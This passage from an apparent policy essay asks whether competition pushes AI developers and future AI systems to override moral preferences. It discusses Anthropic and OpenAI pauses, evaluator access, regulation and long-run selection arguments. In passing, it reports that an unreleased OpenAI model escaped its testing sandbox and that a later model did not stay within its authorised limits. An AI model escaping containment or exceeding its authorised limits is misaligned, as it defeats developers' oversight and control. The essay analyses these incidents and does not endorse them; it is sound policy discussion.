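The 14 days are between a sixth and a quarter of the wait that Amodei says he would accept if it bound everyone. If he is sincere, the difference is a rough measure of how much restraint competition is preventing at Anthropic. It probably overstates the effect, because companies often do less voluntarily than they say they would accept by law, and Congress has not yet tested Anthropic's willingness by asking it to wait 90 days.

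Wanting a slower race is also not necessarily a moral preference, since people who fear that AI could kill everyone fear for themselves too. Sacrifice is better evidence of a moral preference, and the clearest personal example is Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Kim reports in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* that Coxon left Anthropic before his stock options vested and wrote in September that the two companies were "gambling with our lives".

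### Where competition seems to have prevailed

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped the pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company still said it was worried about the same dangers, but it made its response depend on what its rivals were doing, as we would expect from the incentive channel.

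In June, Anthropic used a form of the replacement argument against pausing alone. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reports that, according to Anthropic, a single company could pause more easily than a group but would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going. The argument is strongest when rivals are close behind. If the nearest rival is three months behind, a leader that stopped for good would delay the most dangerous models by about three months, or perhaps a little longer if the rival felt less pressure to hurry. That is far less than the year or two Amodei wants, though researchers could still use the time.

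A rival can also take over work that a developer refuses on moral grounds. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* says that Anthropic rejected an arrangement with the US Department of War, and that OpenAI and Google were then reportedly negotiating to take it up. The employees who signed the letter accused officials of trying to "divide each company with fear that the other will give in". They hoped to defeat this tactic by publicly showing where staff at both companies stood. The vaccine experiment suggests that this could help, since traders who expected others to hold back were less likely to trade.

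Investors add to the pressure. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised in a share listing, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years. To profit from that investment, developers have to outpace their competitors and keep customers from switching to cheaper models that anyone can download.

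Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post critical of the company. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an interview published by the Council on Foreign Relations, former Treasury official Connor Martin notes that AI shares fell in the days after Amodei's September essay. He thinks neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. But he also mentions that Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's listing, so a company can resist some of this pressure if its leaders want to.

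Selection may also happen inside the companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI over safety in 2024, says people there and at other AI companies continually discuss whether they should stop and whether they are "the good guys". If the most worried employees keep resigning, those who remain will object less, even if nobody changes their mind. But two resignations are too few to establish how strong this effect is, and more than 1,200 people who wanted the means to slow down were still in their jobs when they signed the letter.

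The US government has left companies to decide whether to slow AI development. President Trump wrote "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" and repeated that he would not slow AI down, as Mills reports. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI development, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The suspicion is understandable, because China has little reason to welcome a pause that would keep it behind. Amodei says a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States, and he wants to keep advanced chips out of Chinese hands, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains.

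### What restraint has cost

Developers have nevertheless slowed down several times without waiting for a common rule. In August, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment in which the company was testing it, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company stopped training GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost", as it later wrote in *People must remain in control of the future*. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI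 shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

These decisions are hard to reconcile with the claim that no developer can ever slow down alone. They are weaker evidence of conscience, because OpenAI was responding to misbehaviour by its own models. A company that cared only about profit might also stop training a model that attacks other people's computers, since the next attack could bring lawsuits or drive away customers. OpenAI has not quantified how much the decisions weakened its competitive position, and outsiders cannot easily estimate it.

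Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic had had incidents like OpenAI's, though less severe, so this pause has the same two possible explanations.

Anthropic's later delay is a better candidate for a decision made on conscience. The company postponed the pretraining of its next model, the first and most expensive stage of building it, from November to January. Amodei wanted time to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to run it, and to make its behaviour more reliable. He says that no security incident or credible fear of one prompted the delay, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Dozens of engineers moved to safety and security work,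 and more than 100 others are following them, UA.News reports. Smaller research projects continued, which will make up for part of the delay.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. He puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases, and six weeks is 12 to 23 percent of that.

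Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or can check the new one. The company also kept releasing products, including new models in September and November. But Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something, because its prospectus of 26 October mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there could have legal consequences.

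That prospectus also offers a rough check on the race models' prediction that a developer which slows down alone will lose investors. Anthropic told investors about the delay and raised a record sum 24 days later. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent when the delay made headlines on 30 November, though index funds had to buy them that day regardless of the news. Either investors tolerate more restraint than developers fear, or they thought six weeks too short to matter. A year's delay would test their tolerance much more.

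An earlier decision may have set Anthropic back further. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back a model called Mythos from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk" of a several-month lead. If so, Anthropic was still willing to hold back its best model at about the time it dropped its pledge to pause. Dropping the pledge matters to rivals, who can plan around a promise but not around a decision they learn about months later.

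It is unclear whether rivals gained from any of these delays. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), published by Freedom Bunker, a partisan site hostile to Amodei's proposals, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and that Google says the last of them ranks first on an index of coding agents. These releases show that Google kept releasing new models while OpenAI was holding one back, but not that Google benefited from OpenAI's September pause, because it must have started building the models well before then.

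Anthropic's delay came within about two months of OpenAI's September pause. This timing is consistent with a company racing only because others do, but also with the same incidents alarming both companies. OpenAI says it makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. If developers can't tell whether others are holding back, they can hardly hold back in response.

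### Can companies compete on safety?

Amodei believes that rivalry can also raise standards, in what he calls a race to the top. When recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Similarly, in Dewatripont and Tirole's model, a profit-seeking firm behaves better if workers will accept less pay from firms that behave well. Mowshowitz likes Amodei's tactic but suspects that some candidates praise a practice mainly because they want the job. Rivals may then copy it because they overestimate how much recruits care.

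Independent evaluation is the best example so far. In September, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, and Altman made the same promise that day. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had begun work. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and access to internal systems, and can publish their findings without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions.

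Within hours of Amodei's proposal, OpenAI matched this safeguard, at least on paper, but its statement did not offer a waiting period like his. Admitting six evaluators is a small burden for a company and need not slow its training, while a waiting period would be a larger burden. A race to the top may work well for safeguards that are easy to adopt but poorly for those that would make a company lose its lead.

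In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six evaluators are too few to audit a frontier developer, and that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Mowshowitz thinks the companies have not fully kept their promise, because they also want to protect their intellectual property. Mills reports concerns that some evaluators are too close to the industry and share its funders.

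Even so, evaluators could help with the problem OpenAI describes. In Askell and colleagues' example, a company would be careful only if it was at least 60 percent confident that its rival would be careful too. Evaluators inside both companies could provide that confidence if they were free to report on the pace of training as well as its safety.

Amodei admits to a tension in his strategy, since a company in the lead can pull others more strongly towards better practices but also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks the extra influence isn't worth the acceleration, because he considers even Anthropic's standards far too low, and because Amodei himself says a company can still influence others from second place.

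### Do calls for restraint serve the leaders?

Some critics think the leading companies want regulation because it would protect them. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that when rules are made for companies that can afford many lawyers, those companies get to write the rules and shut out everyone else, Freedom Bunker reports. After Anthropic's statement in June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead", according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Others saw the September essay as marketing ahead of the share listing.

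The suspicion fits some of Amodei's proposals better than others. Audits and risk reports cost a small company a larger share of its revenue. If they cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 percent of its revenue on them, and one with $100 million would spend 20 percent. But Amodei wants the law to cover only companies at or near the frontier, which would exempt most small firms until they had nearly caught up.

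The waiting period would probably hurt the leader most. The company with the best model gains most from using it to build the next one, and its rivals can catch up while it waits. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obeyed the rules. A company mainly seeking protection would be more likely to ask Congress to override state laws and limit its liability.

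This makes pure self-interest a less convincing explanation, but it doesn't rule out mixed motives. A leading company might accept a slower race because it would be cheaper and leave the companies in roughly the same order. OpenAI would also have an advantage if regulators adopted its preferred measure of progress, perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist admits that perplexity is hard to compare across companies, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, and outsiders cannot verify the company's figures.

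### The search for a common rule

In September, Altman discussed with his staff a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals, though it was unclear whether the rivals would agree (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). Such a pact might also break competition laws against cartels. Amodei notes that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

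The closest thing to an industry-wide agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed on 29 September. The companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Like the fish farmers' pact on Alexander's lake, the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so only embarrassment would deter a signatory from breaking it as Mike did. Embarrassment may deter six famous companies more than it would a thousand fish farms, but the evaluators would first have to detect the violation.

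State laws bind companies. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. A developer is unlikely to build a separate, less careful model for other states, so these laws could spread good practice as California's limits on car exhaust did. But having to publish a plan does not make a developer slow down. Mowshowitz also points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and kept another as its actual policy, and he worries that companies could satisfy future reporting rules the same way.

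OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about who should make a stronger rule. OpenAI wants developers to agree on capability thresholds and to show that they have adequate safeguards before crossing them, but Diario TI notes that it has not said who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that cheated. Amodei thinks only a law can ensure that most companies comply. His proposal is closer to the binding vote that the test for override requires, and companies' responses to a bill in Congress would show more about their preferences than essays do. A developer whose wish for a slower pace is being overridden should lobby for a mandatory wait even when the bill specifies its length and a penalty.

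An American law would still not bind Chinese developers. If American companies trained two new generations of frontier models a year and waited 90 days after each, the waits would total 180 days, about as long as the entire American lead at the low end of Amodei's estimate. The actual delay would be shorter, because companies could keep working on safety and make some progress without the new model. Amodei thinks the United States can accept this delay if it also tightens its controls on chips. The American and Chinese governments agreed in September to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which may help them respond to an accident but doesn't limit how fast either country's companies can develop AI.

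## Will competition or human values decide the long-run future?

Some philosophers and economists have asked whether people will ever decide what their civilisation becomes in the long run, or whether competition will keep determining it. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls the second possibility an evolutionary future, one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Such a future need not be bad. The term excludes competition that people set up on purpose, such as an election, and compromises that leave everyone a little dissatisfied.

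Assadi's main example is the rise of agriculture. Farming feeds more people per acre than hunting and gathering, so farming communities grew larger and tended to win fights with hunter-gatherers over territory. The losers moved away, died or took up farming. After thousands of years nearly everyone was a farmer, although early farmers were worse fed and sicker than the people they replaced. Jared Diamond called the change humanity's worst mistake. Assadi answers that it wasn't a mistake, because nobody was ever in a position to choose.

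The test for override is hard to apply over such long periods. Hunter-gatherers would probably have voted against farming, but that vote would have excluded the billions of people who exist only because of farming. Assadi asks what the dominant actors would have chosen before the competition began. This approach gives a definite answer but leaves out anyone who had no power at the time.

Competition looks weaker than this today. Many countries, for instance, restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and they could probably grow faster with more of it. Assadi gives two reasons why this freedom to forgo growth may not last. Technology now changes too quickly for any set of institutions to drive out the others, but that change may slow. People also have far more than they need to survive, but population growth could end that. Suppose total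 output stopped growing when the average person had 64 times the minimum needed to live, and the population then doubled every century. After six centuries, the average person would have only the minimum. Rich people currently have few children, so the population might not grow like this, but groups that kept having large families would make up a larger share of each generation.

### Three ways out

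Assadi names three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but that people don't want. States could coordinate strongly enough to ban them without a world government, or defence could become so much easier than attack that a community could ignore its rivals. The hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands kept their way of life partly because, for most of history, farmers had no ships that could reach them.

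Each condition makes escape possible but doesn't guarantee it. A world government that lasted a million years would still have ruled for only a tiny part of the time that Earth will remain habitable. If nothing else could prevent an evolutionary future, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither)

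Someone who puts these three claims at 60, 50 and 50 percent must accept at least a 15 percent chance of an evolutionary future. To get below 1 percent, they would need to put all three at about 20 percent. Assadi gives no estimate of his own and describes most of his material as very speculative. He only wants to show that dismissing the possibility takes a lot of confidence.

However, people's values might survive competition even if none of Assadi's three conditions holds. Those values might put no one at a disadvantage, or they might help the people who hold them. Competition might also select against them so slowly that growth ends first. If there is an even chance that they would survive in one of these ways, the 15 percent falls to 7.5. Human extinction or an AI takeover would also prevent an evolutionary future, and Assadi adjusts for those separately.

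### When nobody needs people's work

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that AI systems will be subject to natural selection because they differ from one another, pass traits on to later versions and spread at different rates. As Ao and Wu summarise his view in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026), an AI system that is free to act badly can behave responsibly when that is useful, but can also take profitable actions that a more constrained system must refuse. The argument is weaker where customers or courts can tell the two kinds of system apart and reward the constrained one.

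People could lose control of the future without any AI system rebelling. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. Firms produce what people want because people earn the money to pay for it. If AI did nearly all work more cheaply than people, wages would shrink and firms would have less reason to serve human customers. A state that lived on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to care what its citizens thought. AI could also give that state more influence over culture, which would make it harder for citizens to organise against it.

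Kulveit and colleagues expect that managers and officials who resist handing work and decisions to AI will be replaced by those who don't. They also think that when people lose influence in one area, they will find it harder to protect their influence in another, since companies that profit from replacing people with AI can spend some of the profit on lobbying.

People might stay rich for a while. If the economy grew a hundredfold while human incomes doubled, people would be twice as rich but would direct about 2 percent of what the economy produced. In a worse case, AI systems would outbid people for land and energy, and many people could no longer afford necessities.

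But people could still pay for what they wanted without working if they owned the AI companies or taxed them. Kulveit and colleagues accept that redistribution could help but think it would have to be on an unprecedented scale. The forecast therefore depends on whether people could win redistribution while governments still needed voters.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in a 2025 talk called *Can Goodness Compete?*, distinguishes work from the values that direct it. For example, a parent who hires a security guard supplies the values that direct the guard's work. Carlsmith thinks people will almost certainly be unable to compete with AI as workers in the long run. But AI systems could compete on their behalf, as the guard works for the parent, so human values might survive even if human labour became worthless.

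### Values that grow at any cost

Carlsmith also separates two problems that he thinks Alexander's essay on Moloch confuses. In the first, competition leaves every rival worse off, as when several civilisations race to colonise space and waste most of what they find. They would all gain from agreeing to slow down, and he is fairly hopeful that better technology will make such agreements easier. In the second, one side has an advantage because of its values, and an agreement cannot remove that advantage.

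His example is an agent with "locust-like" values, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. On reaching a galaxy, it might burn everything there to travel 1 percent faster to the next. Anyone who wanted to use the galaxy for something, even making paperclips, would rather preserve it and could agree with rivals to do so. The locust-like agent has no reason to agree, because it wants to burn galaxies.

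If the locusts could vote, this would be a disagreement among voters. Competition overrides moral preferences here only if we judge the outcome by the preferences people held beforehand, as with the mill owners who came to approve of long hours.

Locusts could arise without anyone deliberately creating them. Carlsmith suspects that agents who come to value growth for its own sake have a slight advantage, which would push the whole population towards such values. But he admits that he chose his example to make agreement impossible, and real competition may never produce anything so extreme. He also doubts that a world of locusts would be without value. They would need to be highly intelligent to build spaceships and fight rivals, and consciousness may come with that kind of intelligence. More ordinary values, such as refusing to lie, protecting frail human bodies or stopping to think before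 acting, could also be a handicap.

How much these handicaps matter depends on how far they slow growth and for how long. Suppose people with such a value own 99 percent of all resources, and rivals without it own the remaining 1 percent. The table shows what share the first group would own later.

| Growth given up each year | Share after 1,000 years | Share after 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 percentage points | 98.9% | 97.3% |
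| 0.1 points | 97.3% | 0.5% |
| 1 point | 0.5% | Almost nothing |

Growth probably can't last 10,000 years. An economy that grew by 2 percent a year for that long would end up about 10⁸⁶ times its original size, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A value that slows its holders' economic growth very slightly might therefore survive until growth ends, after which they would only need to keep what they had. But a value would be nearly gone within a thousand years if it slowed their growth by a full percentage point a year.

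### Can patient people wait?

The AI researcher Paul Christiano doubts that selection favours selfishness at all. Anyone who cares about the distant future, selfishly or not, has reason to survive, gather resources and defend themselves in the meantime. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people will therefore compete just as hard as someone who wants to fill it with copies of himself. They will act differently only when they use what they have gathered. Christiano calls this the strategy-stealing assumption, because an agent with good values can copy whatever strategy works for its rivals.

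Christiano thinks selection favors patience. Suppose two investors each start with 100 and earn 5 percent a year. One spends four-fifths of her return each year, while the other reinvests everything. After a century, the first has about 270 and the second about 13,150. Christiano thinks history has not followed this pattern because animals don't plan far ahead and children don't reliably share their parents' values. Machines that could plan for centuries and copy their values exactly would not have these limitations.

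Patience can serve bad values as well as good ones. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay co-written by the philosopher William MacAskill, points out that a patient person may be saving for monuments to himself or for a mistaken ideology. People might also make the most important decisions before patience has had time to make a difference.

Waiting also works only for values about how to use resources, and many moral preferences are about how to get them. A Staffordshire potter who made children work fourteen hours a day, planning to leave his fortune to a children's charity, would still have harmed those children. Carlsmith gives similar cases, in which the winning strategy involves lying or causing suffering. An agent that objects to either can't copy the strategy and keep its values.

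The values also have to remain unchanged during the wait. Assadi describes how advanced AI might preserve them, since it could store them with digital error correction, it would not die of old age, and its makers could restore an earlier version if its goals drifted. The economist Robin Hanson doubts that anyone can make values permanent. He notes that organisms, firms, legal systems and software all seem to decay as they age, and he thinks a world government without rivals might too.

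Computers can already copy data exactly, which supports the first view. But an AI system that keeps learning has to change, and its makers can't anticipate every situation in which it will have to apply their values. Checking whether its values have drifted also takes effort, and Carlsmith points out that agents who don't care what their successors value can skip it. If the effort required is large, patient agents are at a disadvantage too, and the strategy-stealing assumption fails.

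### Values that competition rewards

Competition may also create values that people would recognise. In a keynote talk, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) argued that human values came from harsh competition. Many competitors can survive such competition. The sea, for example, contains a great many types of plankton, because any type that becomes common gives others an opportunity to exploit it. Among social animals, groups that cooperate beat individuals that don't, so evolution produced affection towards friends and anger towards cheats. Millidge thinks AI systems that had to deal with one another might develop something similar.

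He gives six conditions for this. The agents must have roughly equal power, be able to gain from cooperating, remember how others have behaved, and communicate well. Cheating must be possible but preventable, since many human values exist to prevent it. The agents must also lack the computing power to work out exactly when cheating would benefit them, because otherwise they would not need general rules such as "do not steal".

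AI systems might not meet several of these conditions. If they could read one another's minds, they would not need trust or honour. If they could merge, they might not need to trade. A few might become far more powerful than the rest, though Millidge notes that the strongest agent may still be weaker than all the others combined.

The condition of equal power is the most worrying for people. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people will have little to offer AI systems and few ways to punish them. Values that evolved to support cooperation have often failed to protect those who can't cooperate or retaliate. For example, Forethought notes that people slaughter about 200 million chickens a day, and chickens cannot strike or protest. Millidge's argument is therefore a better reason to expect AI systems to be honest with each other than to be kind to people.

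### AI systems that can only cooperate

Ao and Wu examine whether an AI system with moral constraints can survive when people choose which system to use. In their model, strangers meet in pairs, and each person either cooperates or cheats. In their example, each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 5 and the cooperator earns nothing.

Selfish people care only about what they earn. Conditional cooperators also get satisfaction worth 3 when both sides cooperate, so they prefer cooperating with a cooperator (worth 6) to cheating one (worth 5). But nobody can tell which type the other person is, and a conditional cooperator will cooperate only if she thinks the other person is at least 50 percent likely to cooperate. If a third of people are conditional cooperators, everyone cheats and earns 1.

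Suppose people act through AI systems, and each can see which kind the other is using. A moral AI can only cooperate, while an unconstrained AI leaves its user free to cheat. A conditional cooperator who meets someone using a moral AI knows she can safely cooperate. When a third of people are conditional cooperators, 60 percent of those cooperators adopt the moral AI, or one person in five overall.

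| | Average earnings before | Average earnings after |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators with the moral AI | 1 | 1 |
| Conditional cooperators with the unconstrained AI | 1 | 1.4 |
| Selfish people | 1 | 1.8 |

Users of the moral AI earn no more than before, but they get the satisfaction of cooperating in a third of their meetings. Selfish people gain the most because they can cheat the one person in five whose AI cannot cheat them back. Ao and Wu assume that the types who earn more gradually become more common. The share of conditional cooperators therefore falls from a third towards a sixth, at which point nobody finds the moral AI worth using. Everyone then cheats and earns 1, as at the start, but there are half as many conditional cooperators.

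This is the selection channel, since no individual changes her values. It also differs from Hendrycks's argument because the constraint is useful. It lets people trust one another, but selfish people get most of the benefit. The result depends on the assumption that earnings determine which preferences spread. But people also learn values from parents and neighbours who earn very little, and a law that punished cheats could remove their advantage.

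Cooperators may be able to prevent the loss by refusing to deal. Suppose each person can see the other's AI and decline the meeting. If either declines, both get 2. Everyone might then use the moral AI and turn away anyone who doesn't. A selfish person who switched to the unconstrained AI would get 2 instead of 3, so he would keep the moral one. Everyone would earn the same, and the share of conditional cooperators would stop falling.

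However, Ao and Wu find other stable outcomes in which selfish people still earn more, and none in which they earn less. Refusal can therefore stop the decline only if people settle on an outcome in which selfish people earn no more than others, and it cannot reverse the decline. It also protects only the parties to a deal. A factory's neighbours can't refuse a sale between the factory and its customers, and people can't stop an invasion by withholding consent.

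### Would people choose well if they could?

Even if people brought competition under control, Forethought thinks they would be unlikely to agree on a good future. People agree about health and wealth today largely because both are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty, they will pursue what they value for its own sake, and may find that they value different things. Differences that seem small now may become very large as people pursue those goals further.

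Forethought is more hopeful about trade between people with different morals. Suppose one group wants a comfortable, familiar world, and another wants as much happiness in the universe as possible. The first group could take the Milky Way and the second every other reachable galaxy, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Even a small minority with the right values might achieve a lot this way. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 percent of what it could be. Partly because of such arguments, he now puts it at 5 to 10 percent.

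Bargaining also lets people make threats. If they used 1 percent of all resources to carry out threats, and the resulting harm counted a hundred times as much as the same amount of good, the harm would outweigh all the good in the other 99 percent. Trade also achieves little between groups that each want as much as possible of the same thing. Forethought, citing Assadi, lists an evolutionary future among the obstacles that could prevent any such bargain. Moral trade is therefore mostly an account of what people could do after escaping competition, and does not show that they will escape it.

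### Attackers and defenders

If defence is much easier than attack, a community can keep values that put it at a competitive disadvantage by holding on to what it already has. Some writers expect defence to be easier in space, because distances are enormous and the expansion of the universe will eventually put groups of galaxies out of each other's reach. One reader of Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defenders will have the advantage at perhaps 80 percent, and concluded that leaving locusts unchecked would lose only about 20 percent of the future's value. Carlsmith is struck by how confident people are in such claims, given that nobody has fought a war of this kind.

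Strong defence also protects whoever arrives first, even if it is a locust. A ship that travels 1 percent faster than its rival finishes a million-year journey about 10,000 years earlier, and if defenders always win, that lead is enough to hold the galaxy permanently. The same reader worried that a rush to launch probes would disadvantage people who wanted to reflect before launching. Strong defence therefore helps cautious people most once they hold the resources, and may hurt them while most resources are still unclaimed.

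If attackers have the advantage, people would need a treaty or a world government to protect such values. Assadi shows why a treaty is hard to keep. Suppose two countries agree that one would have a 60 percent chance of winning a war, and divide the disputed territory 60 to 40 to avoid fighting. The stronger country can then use its larger share to demand more. In principle, rivals could jointly build machines to enforce their agreement, but each would have to trust the other's engineers. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants had to write software that appeared to verify nuclear disarmament honestly but secretly helped one side cheat. The winning program could be made to accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead.

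Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would probably require limits on competition, at least from locust-like agents, despite the dangers of giving anyone the power to impose them. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan on the worst of these dangers, a global tyranny. Its subjects could not see people living better abroad, and it could stagnate without falling behind any rival. Values that barely slow growth may survive without a government powerful enough to limit competition, so the argument for such a government is only as strong as the evidence that the values it would protect slow growth substantially.
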